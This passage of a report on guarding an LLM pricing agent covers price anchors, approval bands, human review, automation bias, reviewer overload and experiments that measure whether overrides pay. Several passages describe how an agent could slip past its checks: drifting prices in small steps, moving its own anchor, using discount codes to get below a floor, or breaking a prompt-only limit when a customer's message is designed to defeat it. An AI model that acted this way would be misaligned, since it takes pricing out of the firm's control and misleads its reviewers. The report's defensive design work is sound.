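| Ceiling | $160 | A very high price, whatever the reason |
| Approval band | Within 10% of the anchor, now $108 to $132 | A large override that nobody has seen |
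| Cap on each change | 5% a day without approval | A sudden jump |
| Expiry date | The day the fact should stop being true, or seven days at most | An override that everyone has forgotten |
| Return to the anchor | Whenever the agent fails to give a valid price | A gap or an error on the shelf |

A person should set the floor and ceiling in dollars, because the anchor can be wrong too. If a data error cut the anchor from $120 to $12, the approval band would move with it, to between $10.80 and $13.20, and only a fixed floor would stop a sale at that price. If the anchor falls outside the hard limits, the software should keep the last approved price and alert someone.

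The cap on each change gives the firm time to see how customers react, but it also delays good overrides. If a stock-out raises the best price to $140, a price that moves by 5% a day doesn't get there until the fourth day, and the delay costs about $37 in total. A reviewer should be able to approve the whole move at once. The cap also shouldn't apply when the price returns to the anchor, because an override would then keep affecting the price for days after the reason for it had ended.

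Moving a price to the nearest permitted value, as Tao Factory does, makes sense when the proposal is slightly out of range. But if the agent misplaces a decimal point and proposes $1,260 instead of $126, the nearest permitted price is $160, which costs $1,600 a week if the anchor is right. A price that far out of range is a sign that something has failed, so the anchor is the safer choice. The anchor is also safer if the agent gives no answer, cites no evidence or can't reach its search tool.

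These limits apply to one product at a time. An agent that misreads one news story could raise thousands of prices by 5% on the same night without breaking any of the limits. A large catalogue also needs a limit on how many prices the agent can move away from their anchors at once.

### Why the software must measure from the anchor

If the software compares each price only with yesterday's, small changes can add up to a large one. Ten daily rises of 5% multiply the price by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, so the $120 product would cost about $195 even though every rise obeyed the cap. An agent could easily drift this way if it treats its own last price as evidence of what the product is worth.

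The approval band catches the drift early because it is based on the total distance from the anchor. The price would reach $132.30 on the second day and go to the reviewer. The $160 ceiling alone would not stop the drift until the sixth day.

Tao Factory limits each day's price change to 0.2 times the list price, measured from the previous day's price. A product selling at half its list price can therefore rise by 40% in one day and reach the full list price in three. Ma and colleagues report that the agent made fewer large daily changes than the statistical model did, so it seems to have stayed well within the limit.

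Measuring from the anchor works only if the agent can't move the anchor. The agent should have no permission to edit it, just as Trip.com's agent can't edit the original forecast. The agent can also move the anchor indirectly, because some statistical models recommend a change from the current price, and after an override the current price is the one the agent set. To prevent this, the firm should calculate the anchor from its estimate of demand, or keep comparing the agent's price with the anchor from the day the override began.

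### Why discretion often takes the form of a range

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where a manager must decide how much freedom to give a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström treated this as a choice of which actions to permit when the manager can't use pay to influence the decision. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), worked out when the best set of permitted actions is a single range. An LLM has no financial stake in its decisions, but a firm faces much the same problem if the LLM's prices are consistently too high or consistently too low.

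Suppose the right price for the product is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $140. The agent can identify the right price but always proposes $8 more. With no limits on the agent, the firm loses 8², or $64, a week. Keeping the price at $120 would cost $133 a week on average, so the agent is useful despite its bias.

Now add a cap of *c* dollars. It matters only when the agent proposes more than *c*, which happens when the right price is above *c* − 8. In all those cases the firm charges *c*. The best single price for a group of cases is the average of their right prices, and here those run evenly from *c* − 8 to 140. So

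*c* = ((*c* − 8) + 140) / 2

which gives *c* = $132. This cap reduces the average loss from $64 to about $47 a week. If the agent instead leans $8 low, a floor of *f* dollars matters when the right price is below *f* + 8, and

*f* = (100 + (*f* + 8)) / 2

which gives *f* = $108.

This floor and cap are the edges of the approval band for the $120 product. The firm can use both without knowing whether the agent leans high or low. An agent that leans $8 high never proposes less than $108, so the floor costs the firm nothing, and the cap likewise costs nothing if the agent leans $8 low.

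Things would get worse if the software also banned prices in the middle of the range, say between $115 and $125. An agent that wanted one of those prices would take the nearest permitted one, up to $5 higher or lower. These shifts cancel out on average, so the lean would remain, and the extra scatter would cost about $8 a week in the cases affected. This assumes that all the right prices are equally likely. When they aren't, a gap can be worthwhile, so in theory an unbroken range is often, but not always, the best limit.

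The more the agent leans toward high prices, the less freedom it should have. The best price cap is $140 minus the lean. If the lean is $20, the cap is $120, and the firm does best to charge $120 every time.

The $132 cap is a safer choice than subtracting $8 from every proposal until the firm has measured the agent's lean and found it stable. If the lean is constant, subtracting $8 would remove the whole loss, provided the agent doesn't respond by asking for more. A human subordinate would notice the correction and do that, but an LLM probably wouldn't. However, an agent's lean can depend on who is asking, or disappear when the firm changes models. If it disappears, subtracting $8 costs $64 a week, while the cap costs only about $4.

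### When a human-set guardrail helps or harms

The delegation example assumes that the firm knows the range of right prices, but in practice a manager has to guess it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) shows when a limit based on such a guess improves an algorithm's decision. Its results are mathematical and concern ordinary statistical algorithms, not LLMs.

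A cap that is never below the best price can't reduce expected profit, provided that profit rises to a single peak and then falls as the price increases. Whenever such a cap changes the algorithm's price, it lowers that price toward the best one. A cap below the best price blocks some good decisions, but it can still increase expected profit if it prevents larger mistakes. The $132 cap is too low in one case out of five but still saves money overall.

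But a guardrail usually stops helping once there is plenty of data, because the algorithm keeps improving while the manager's guess stays the same. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an algorithm estimates a number by averaging past observations. Suppose its typical error is $10. A cap is then sure to help if it is typically no more than about $7 too low when it errs on the low side. With four times as much data, the algorithm's error falls to $5 and the $7 limit falls to about $3.50.

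They give three situations in which a guardrail can help however much data the algorithm has. In one, the algorithm can't see a competitor. Suppose sales are 200 − 2*p* + *q*, where *p* is the firm's price and *q* the rival's, and the product costs nothing to make. If the two prices have always moved together, the algorithm estimates sales as 200 − *p* and recommends $100. If the rival now charges $70, charging $100 brings in $7,000, while matching the rival brings in $9,100. Matching the rival's lower price earns more than keeping the algorithm's price, unless the rival has gone far below the normal competitive level.

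A guardrail can also help when the algorithm assumes the wrong kind of demand, but the gain may be small. Suppose the product costs $40, doubling its price cuts sales to a quarter, and the firm has tried 11 evenly spaced prices from $40 to $200. The best price is $80, but a straight line fitted to those sales gives about $107. A manager looking only at past profits sees that $88 did best and keeps the price between the neighbouring tested prices, $72 and $104. The software then charges $104, which reduces the lost profit only from about 6% to 5%.

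The remaining situation is faulty data. If one record in ten overstates sales by 50 units, an algorithm that doesn't correct for the error will forecast five units too many, and more records of the same quality won't help. Capping the forecast then does no harm if the cap is at most five units below the highest true value.

An LLM agent's errors don't automatically shrink as sales data build up, so its guardrails are likely to stay useful for longer than a statistical model's. But the firm should still widen the agent's limits if its record improves, since a limit that once prevented mistakes may later block good prices.

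### What a limit in a prompt can't guarantee

In the freight experiment, the unconstrained LLM's only price limit was an instruction never to exceed a ceiling. Nguyen and colleagues report agreements, savings and withdrawn offers, but these don't show how often the LLM kept to the ceiling.

Instructing an agent not to set certain prices makes those prices less likely, but not impossible. If an agent broke its limit once in 10,000 prices, a small test would probably miss the problem, but a firm that reprices 200,000 products every night would get about 20 forbidden prices a night. The failure rate may also rise when a customer writes a message designed to defeat the instruction, or when the firm switches to a new model. If the instruction is to stay within 10% of the anchor, the LLM also has to do the arithmetic, and may get it wrong.

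Training doesn't remove the need to check the agent's prices. Ma and colleagues trained their agent only on example prices within its limits, but their software still checks every price before it takes effect.

The check has to cover every way the agent can change what a customer pays, including discount codes like those in Project Vend. If the agent lists the $120 product at $108, the price is within the approval band, but a 25% discount code brings it down to $81, below the $90 floor. The software should test the final price after discounts, and the agent should have no way to change that price without passing the test and no permission to alter the limits.

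## Having people review the agent's prices

Unlike the software limits, a reviewer can open the source behind a price change and judge whether the change suits the product. But a person can only review carefully for a few hours a day, and people tend to agree with advice that is usually right. The firm therefore has to choose which prices a person sees and arrange the review so that the person really checks them.

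### Which prices go to a person

Four conditions give good grounds for sending a price to a reviewer:

| Condition | Example for the $120 product | What the reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| The price is outside the approval band | $141 during a rival's stock-out | A check before the firm risks a larger loss |
| The type of event is new | An actress used the product on television | A judgment about size, since no past case shows it |
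| The evidence is weak | A customer writes that a rival charges $100 | A phone call or a second source |
| The product sells in large volume | Any override, if the firm sells 8,000 units a week instead of 80 | A check on a small change that moves a lot of money |

The usual approval band covers only the first condition. For the others, the firm can narrow the band, to zero if necessary, so that even a small override needs a person's approval. If the product sold 100 times as many units at every price and the anchor is right, an override to $132 would cost $14,400 a week instead of $144. To keep the possible loss at $144, the firm would have to narrow the band from $12 either side of the anchor to $1.20.

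A product that earns only $60 a week doesn't justify a reviewer's time, so an agent that is unsure what to charge for it should keep the statistical model's price.

Microsoft recommended a similar approach for AI agents in general, telling the American standards agency NIST that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A firm using an agent to set prices should judge uncertainty from the evidence and past errors, not from the agent's stated confidence.

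These rules only catch proposals to change a price. If the agent overlooks a stock-out, it makes no proposal, so nobody reviews the price. Software can find some of these cases by listing products that share a confirmed event but kept their anchors, such as the large size of a product when the agent raised the price of the small one.

### What the reviewer sees and records

People often approve an agent's action without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of mishaps with agents that had access to users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed the command the agent wanted to run but not its effect on the files. A pricing screen that shows only "$141" and a paragraph of argument has the same fault. The reviewer also needs to know how far the price is from the anchor, what the price would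 cost if the fact used to justify it were false, and when the price expires.

The screen should first show the anchor, the reported fact, a link to its source, and what happened in past cases. It should reveal the agent's proposal, argument and expiry date only after the reviewer has opened the source and entered a price. The reviewer can then accept the proposal, change the price or the expiry date, reject it, or ask for more evidence. The anchor stays in place until the reviewer decides.

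Changing a price should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The hotel software described earlier had this problem, since it let users accept a price with one click.

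Here is a completed record for the $141 proposal, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 9:10 |
| Reason for referral | Outside the approval band of $108 to $132 |
| Anchor | $120, from a model with no data on rivals' stock |
| Reported fact | The rival is out of stock until Friday |
| Source | Distributor's stock list, which the reviewer opened |
| Past cases | Five stock-outs, with an estimated best price $10 below the anchor in one and $5, $20, $30 and $55 above it in the others |
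| Reviewer's first price | $138 |
| Agent's proposal | $141 for seven days |
| Possible loss | $441 a week if the anchor is right |
| Decision | Accept $141, but end the override on Friday |
| Reason | The list gives Friday as the restocking date |
| Price that took effect | $141 from 9:12 |
| Result | Sales during the override, to add on Friday |

The reviewer did not need to dispute the last $3, because if $138 was the best price, charging $141 would cost only $9 a week. The expiry date mattered more, because the agent's seven-day expiry would have kept the price high after the rival restocked.

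The reviewer's first price also shows how much the agent influenced the decision. If a reviewer writes $125 and then accepts the agent's $141 without naming a new fact, the proposal probably changed their mind. One such case means little, but if it happens every day, the firm is paying for reviews that rarely check the agent's prices.

### How many reviewers the firm needs

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 prices a day and the rules refer 3% of them to a person. At two minutes each, the 300 referrals take ten hours. If a reviewer can work carefully for five hours a day, the firm needs two reviewers on every day that prices change.

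This estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* (Sartipi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a price auditor at Amazon checks three products an hour. The 3% may also be too low. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. The test didn't concern prices, but it shows that two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review.

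| Share referred | Prices a day | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 300 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 33 | 333 |
| 29.6% | 2,960 | 99 | 987 |
| 39.2% | 3,920 | 131 | 1,307 |

Two minutes is realistic only if the software has already found the source and the past cases. A call to a distributor could take longer.

Referrals also arrive in bursts. A port strike could push 2,000 proposals into the queue in one morning, and reviewing them one by one would take 67 hours. Since they all rest on the same fact, a reviewer can check the strike once, approve a rule for the affected products, and look separately at those with the most money at stake. If the queue is still too long, the software should keep the anchor for the remaining products instead of approving the proposals automatically. A firm can put the riskiest proposals first by ranking them by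 forecast profit, as Huelden and colleagues did with Zalando's overrides.

### What overload and trust do to the review

An overloaded reviewer usually keeps approving prices but stops checking them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. In 80 of the reports about file agents, users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, told NIST that approval fatigue is a core weakness of human review. A 99% approval rate could therefore mean either that the agent sets excellent prices or that reviewers have stopped checking them.

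Even a reviewer with enough time may trust the agent too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Reviewers could come to trust a pricing agent in the same way if it does well in its first month.

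Other medical studies found a similar effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when an LLM gave them wrong advice.

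Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Training also seems to help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents at the higher training level had less than a tenth of the odds of showing the bias, although only about 20 residents took part.

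An experienced pricing manager who sees the results of her decisions will probably do better than the online participants. But none of these studies tested people who approve hundreds of prices a day, and their results vary too much for a firm to assume that its reviewers catch most errors. The firm can measure how many they catch by mixing a few proposals with known faults into the queue, such as one based on a stock-out that ended last week. If reviewers accept 12 out of 20, they are catching fewer than half of these mistakes. The software must stop the planted prices from taking effect.

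*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that firms keep reviewers alert by moving them between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and tracking how acceptance rates change as they tire. It also recommends that nobody give an approval they would benefit from. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on units sold shouldn't approve price cuts.

### Why the reviewer should choose a price before reading the argument

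A reviewer who starts with the agent's argument may judge how well it reads. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can make people rely on the advice too much, but they help when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone.

This suggests that the agent's explanation should give facts a reviewer can check in seconds, such as "the distributor's list shows no stock until Friday". A reviewer can't quickly check a claim like "customers increasingly see this as a premium product", so it is more likely to get the price approved than to help the reviewer find a mistake. Questioning the agent doesn't replace checking the source, because a small model may reverse its answer when a user just asks "Are you sure?" and names another price.

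Deciding first doesn't remove automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and of the United States Military Academy made an identification and then saw AI advice. They still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. In the pricing review, the reviewer has also already seen the $120 anchor, which may pull the first price towards it.

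In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged the output of an AI that they knew was right most of the time. It was hard to give them help that improved their judgments, which is another reason to have modest expectations of human review.

### Approval beforehand or sampling afterwards

A person can approve a price before it takes effect or check a sample of prices later. Approval can prevent a loss, but it delays good overrides as well as bad ones.

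If the stock-out behind the $141 proposal is real and the best price is $140, keeping the anchor while the proposal waits for review costs about $57 a day, or less than $5 for a two-hour queue. If the stock-out is false, charging $141 costs $63 a day, or $252 over four days. With a two-hour queue, review therefore saves money on average if more than about 2% of such proposals are bad and the reviewer catches them all. With a one-day queue, the threshold is about 18%. If the reviewer catches only half the bad proposals, the thresholds rise to about 4% and 31%, so a slow, careless review can lose more money than it saves.

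Reviewers can also spoil good prices. Sele and Chugunova (2022) found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations when they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

Sampling suits the thousands of small overrides inside the approval band. Checking 100 of them at random each day takes a reviewer a little over three hours. If 1% of these prices are bad, a day's sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a week's samples will almost certainly include one. The firm won't catch most individual mistakes this way, but it will learn how common they are and can narrow the band. The sample needs to be random because a reviewer who picks strange-looking prices will miss mistakes that look normal.

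*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people who approve each decision, people who monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, and people who set its goals and review its overall results. A firm can have someone approve each large override and check a sample of the small ones, while a manager reviews the totals each month. But sampling is a poor choice, even for small overrides, if the firm can't take the price back, such as after a customer has accepted a written quote, because the reviewer may find the mistake too late to correct it.

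### Amazon's automated first screen

Software can also screen prices that no person would otherwise see. Sartipi and colleagues built an LLM system for Amazon that looks for prices that are too high, but not too low. It finds similar products and asks an LLM which ones a customer would compare. The LLM then judges whether each is better or worse than the target product in quality, features, brand and quantity. A much cheaper product that is at least as good counts as evidence that the target costs too much. A single worse product with a higher price clears the target, so the system could miss an overpriced target if another seller has overpriced a worse product by mistake.

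The reported 76.3% agreement with human auditors comes from a test on 185 products that Amazon's internal systems had flagged and auditors had then cleared. The new system repeated the false alarm on about 44 of them. Because the test included only products that auditors had cleared, a system that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

A separate set of 40 products included some that auditors considered overpriced. Here the system had a precision of 1.00, meaning that every product it flagged really was overpriced. Its recall, the share of overpriced products that it flagged, was only 0.38. The F1 score combines the two:

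F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1.00 × 0.38 / 1.38 = 0.55

So the system missed more than 60% of the overpriced products. The sample was also tiny. Sartipi and colleagues write that half of the 40 products were overpriced, but a recall of 0.38 isn't possible with 20 overpriced products. It fits three out of eight, and most of the other recall figures in the paper are also eighths. If only eight products were overpriced, the perfect precision rests on three correct flags.

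The system's strictness depends on how much cheaper a comparable product must be before it counts:

| Minimum price gap | Overpriced products caught | Flags that were right | Difficult cases cleared | Share of 5,400 popular products flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 75% | 67% | 52.6% | 14.9% |
| 50% (the main setting) | 38% | 100% | 76.3% | 7.8% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 94.6% | 2.4% |

At the main setting, the screen would not flag the $141 price even if the stock-out were false, because similar products at $120 are only 15% cheaper. A flag is a good reason to send a price to a person, but unflagged prices still need any review that the other rules require.

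The screen would also add to the reviewers' queue. Flagging 7.8% of 10,000 prices would give them 780 to check, or 26 hours of work at two minutes each. The researchers want the system to flag fewer than 10% of products, ideally about 5%, to avoid overwhelming reviewers. They estimate that screening costs about 10.5 cents a product, so screening all 10,000 would cost $1,053 a day, compared with $300 for the ten hours of human review in the staffing calculation, at $30 an hour. Newer models may be cheaper than the one they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but changing models can also change the workload. In a version of the system where the LLM chose the price gap itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 10.4% of the popular products, while the newer Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 24.2% with the same prompts.

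### How overrides change what the algorithm learns

A reviewer's decision also affects later anchors, because the statistical model learns from sales at the prices customers saw. Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang studied this in a 2026 paper. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary from CRA, the consulting firm where Cohen works, reports that a mix of human and algorithmic pricing can beat either alone, but only when people's judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to give it new information and isn't so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's advantage. Early overrides help mainly by improving what the algorithm learns, and later ones help most when they correct its errors. The summary doesn't include the size of these effects.

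If the firm has always charged about $120 for the invented product, its records contain almost no information about how many customers would buy at $141. An override to $141 supplies that information, which is most useful when the model has little data.

A good override can also distort the model's later estimates. In an ordinary week the firm charges $120 and sells 80 units. During the stock-out, demand is 240 − *p*, so at $141 it sells 99. If the model has no input for the stock-out, it may estimate from the higher price and higher sales that demand barely falls as the price rises. The next anchor will then be too high. To prevent this, the firm should give the model the event as an input or leave those days out of its training data.

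Approvals cause a similar problem if the firm uses them to train the agent. A tired reviewer who accepts everything produces hundreds of examples that mark the agent's prices as correct. Sales results are better training data, because an approval shows only that a person didn't object.

### Whether approval makes old data valid for a new policy

A firm that replaces its pricing system would like to train the new one on old sales. The old prices came from a different policy, or rule for choosing prices, so researchers normally correct for the difference by giving more weight to past cases in which the new policy would probably have chosen the same price. Miroshnichenko argues that this correction is unnecessary for holiday lets if a person approved prices under both policies and behaved the same way each time, because the prices that took effect then follow the same pattern under both.

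His own formula contradicts this. Let *q* be the probability that the reviewer accepts a recommendation. Otherwise the reviewer sets a preferred price. The probability that a given price takes effect is then

*q* × (probability that the policy recommends it) + (1 − *q*) × (1 if it is the reviewer's preferred price, 0 if not)

Suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of recommendations and otherwise charges $120. The old policy always recommends $110 and the new one always recommends $130.

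| Price that takes effect | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| $110 | 80% | 0% |
| $120 | 20% | 20% |
| $130 | 0% | 80% |

The two patterns match only if the policies make the same recommendations or the reviewer accepts none of them. If the reviewer accepted 10%, the patterns would be fairly similar, but neither policy would have much influence on the price. Miroshnichenko concedes in the appendix that the recommendations have to agree, which "need not hold in general".

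The appendix then makes a weaker claim, that old data can give the new system a starting point if both policies choose from the same list of prices. This is partly right, because past sales at $110 can show how customers respond to $110, whichever policy recommended it, if the records include everything that affected both the price and demand. But this is equally true without human approval, and approval can make the data harder to use because a reviewer may change a price without recording why.

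Miroshnichenko used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are, to compare the prices that took effect under the two policies. He reports *p* = 0.000, which is strong evidence that the prices follow different patterns, though he calls it a "strong match". Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same pattern. It doesn't show how much the patterns differ.

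In Miroshnichenko's simulations, starting with old data reduced the revenue lost while the system learned, by 11.7% after 50 rounds and 6.4% after 200. Weighting the old data in the usual way did worse than using none, because it left the equivalent of about 52 useful cases out of 1,097. But he fitted the simulated customers to the same old data, which he acknowledges may make the test circular. The results also don't support the claim that approval makes the two policies' prices match.

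Past pricing data also commonly leave out some possible prices, perhaps including the best one, according to *A Tale of Two Cities* (Bian, Wang and Qi, 2024). In the example above, the firm has never charged $130, so its approval history can't show how many customers would buy at that price.

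## Testing the agent and measuring whether its overrides pay

Gaps in past sales data also limit what a firm can learn about a pricing agent before customers see its prices. A careful firm starts with tests that cost almost nothing if the agent fails, and risks real money only later.

### Four stages of release

| Stage | What the firm can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Whether the agent finds known events and keeps to its limits | How customers would have responded to a price the firm never charged |
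| Running beside the live system | Whether the agent copes with current data, and how many prices it would refer to a person | How customers respond to its prices |
| Small live share | Whether its overrides make money in the cases tested | What happens in rare events or at full scale |
| Wider use | How the agent performs at full scale | What the anchor would have earned, unless the firm keeps a comparison group |

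In a replay, the firm gives the agent the anchor and the documents that existed on a past day, then records the price it proposes. The documents must be copies saved at the time, because today's web pages may reveal how the event turned out. The cases should also be more recent than the LLM's training data.

Replay is a good way to find missed overrides. For example, it might show that the agent proposed no change in 40 of 100 known stock-outs. But it can't show what the agent's prices would have earned. For that, the firm would need a simulator of its customers, and Ma and colleagues write that online retail lacks reliable ones.

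Next, the agent runs beside the live system for several weeks. It proposes prices from the latest data, and software logs them while customers still see the anchor. The firm learns how often the search tool fails and how long the reviewers' queue would be. It should count the proposals and also add up the revenue they would affect. Huelden and colleagues report that managers' overrides at Zalando covered about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue. This stage can't show whether customers would complain more if complaining led to lower prices.

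The agent then sets prices for a small share of cases. *LLP* (2025) reports such a test of an LLM that suggests prices to people selling second-hand goods. For ten days, the LLM and the older method each served 20% of the platform's traffic. With the LLM, 17% of sellers submitted the suggested price unchanged, compared with 6% before, but total sales value rose by only 0.7%. A firm that judged the LLM by how often sellers accepted its prices would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

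The first live cases should be ones where a mistake would lose little money, such as low-volume products during events the firm has records of. Zalando's pilot also used low-risk cases, and its sharp rise in profit didn't reappear when Zalando blocked good and bad overrides alike. A successful pilot is therefore a reason to run a larger test before giving the agent more discretion.

### Why untouched prices are the wrong comparison

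*Override value* is the profit earned with overrides minus the profit the anchor would have earned in the same cases. The firm can see the first amount but has to estimate the second.

Comparing overridden prices with prices the agent left alone is easy but misleading. Overrides happen on unusual days, so the comparison mixes the effect of the price with the effect of the day. The $120 product shows how large the error can be. In the first two rows below, a rival's stock-out has raised weekly demand to 240 − *p*. In the third, demand has fallen to 160 − *p*.

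| Override | Profit with the override | Apparent gain over an ordinary week ($6,400) | Profit at the anchor in the same week | Override value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raise to $140 | $10,000 | +$3,600 | $9,600 | +$400 |
| Raise to $160 | $9,600 | +$3,200 | $9,600 | $0 |
| Cut to $100 | $3,600 | −$2,800 | $3,200 | +$400 |

The shortcut makes a worthless increase look excellent and a good price cut look disastrous.

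Giving overridden cases less weight doesn't solve this. Miroshnichenko gives cases in which a person changed the recommended price a weight of −0.5 and calls this a reduced weight. But in a regression, a negative weight improves the overall score when the model fits those cases badly. Even a small positive weight wouldn't show what the recommended price would have earned.

### Returning a random share of overrides to the anchor

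The firm can estimate override value by keeping the anchor for a random share of proposed overrides. The agent proposes an override, and the reviewer approves it if approval is required. Software then randomly selects, for example, half of the overrides to take effect and keeps the anchor for the rest. With enough cases, both groups contain a similar mix of stock-outs, holidays and mistakes, so the difference in their average profit estimates the override value per case.

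Zalando kept its similar tests secret from managers so they couldn't change their proposals in response. An agent that doesn't know about the test could still respond to it by noticing that the price hasn't changed and proposing the same override again the next day. The software should therefore make the random draw once per case and keep the result until the override would have expired.

The firm should analyse every case in the group the draw assigned it to, even if someone later changes the price. Otherwise people's choices about which prices to change would bias the comparison again. The firm should also keep counting profit after the override ends. Ma and colleagues note that a price can affect a product's position in search results and recommendations, and so its sales, for several days.

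The draw should exclude cases where the anchor is clearly wrong, such as when a data error has cut it to $12. It should also exclude prices the firm has already promised to a customer.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose profit per case varies with a standard deviation of $600, and the firm wants to detect an override value of $100. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a $100 gain if it exists. The number of cases in each group is

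*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (600 / 100)² ≈ 565

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The firm needs 1,130 proposed overrides in total, which takes about 23 weeks at 50 a week. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of cases needed. Detecting a $50 gain takes about 2,260 cases in each group, while detecting a $200 gain takes about 141.

If the overrides really gain $100 each, returning 565 of them to the anchor costs the firm $56,500. Returning only one in ten cuts this to about $31,400, but the test then needs about 3,140 proposals and takes 63 weeks.

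Including products without overrides makes the test much weaker. In Zalando's second experiment, about 7% of product-country pairs had an approved override. If the same share of products had overrides here, a gain of $100 per override would average $7 per product, and the firm would need about 115,000 products in each group to detect it. The comparison should include only cases in which the agent proposed an override.

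Data on earlier sales can reduce the number of cases a test needs. Huelden and colleagues compared changes in profit from before the test, which removes some of the permanent differences between products. If earlier profit explains half the variation between cases, adjusting for it roughly halves the number needed. Huelden and colleagues also grouped their clusters of similar products by revenue and randomly drew half of each group, so that most of the bestsellers couldn't end up on one side of the test by chance.

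Some businesses will still have too few sales to test whether overrides pay. Miroshnichenko estimates that a small holiday let gets five to eight booked nights a month, and that an ordinary learning algorithm needs more than 200 booked nights to distinguish between prices. That would take two to three years. An owner with one such property can't get a result soon enough for it to be useful, so it is more realistic to set narrow limits on overrides or pool results from similar properties.

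### When one product's price moves another's sales

The test assumes that an override on one product doesn't affect the products it is compared with. This assumption often fails in shops because customers switch between similar products, a problem called *interference*.

Suppose the firm sells two similar products that each cost it $40 per unit, and each sells 120 units at $120 while a rival is out of stock. If the firm raises the price of one to $140, 20 customers stop buying it, but 10 of them buy the other product instead.

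| Prices | Profit on the first product | Profit on the second product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both $120 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| First $140, second $120 | $10,000 | $10,400 |
| Both $140 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

If the draw allows the first override and returns the second price to the anchor, overriding appears to lose $400, but allowing both overrides would earn $1,400 more per product than blocking both. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) finds the same danger in calculations based on Airbnb's Boston market. If listings are slightly too cheap and customers switch readily between them, a test can wrongly suggest that prices are too high.

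Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured interference on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. In March 2019, the company charged higher fees on about half of 2.6 million listings. The researchers had sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that people tended to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomized the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee.

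The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when the researchers randomized fees by individual listing, and by 0.277 when they randomized by cluster. They attribute 19.76% of the first estimate to interference, give or take about nine percentage points. The true share is probably higher, because some guests compare listings in different clusters.

Interference is harder to measure when only some prices change. In an earlier version of the study, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) also tested a new algorithm that suggested prices to hosts, many of whom ignored the suggestions. The researchers estimated the share due to interference at 54%, but the estimate wasn't statistically significant even with 4.5 million listings.

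Pricing software can also cause interference. When Zalando blocked managers' discounts, prices across the test group fell very slightly, even though the products whose discounts were blocked cost more. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm lowered other prices to keep the overall price level in balance. A firm whose anchors depend on each other should check whether resetting one overridden price to its anchor changes the other anchors.

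### Randomising by market or by period

The Airbnb study suggests randomly assigning whole clusters of similar products. Zalando did this too, with clusters designed so that customers would rarely switch between them. This lowers precision, because profits on products in the same cluster tend to rise and fall together. If each cluster has 20 cases and the correlation between their profits is 0.05, the required number of cases almost doubles, from 565 to about 1,100 in each arm of the test. The same problem arises when one port strike leads to 300 overrides, because they amount to far fewer than 300 independent cases.

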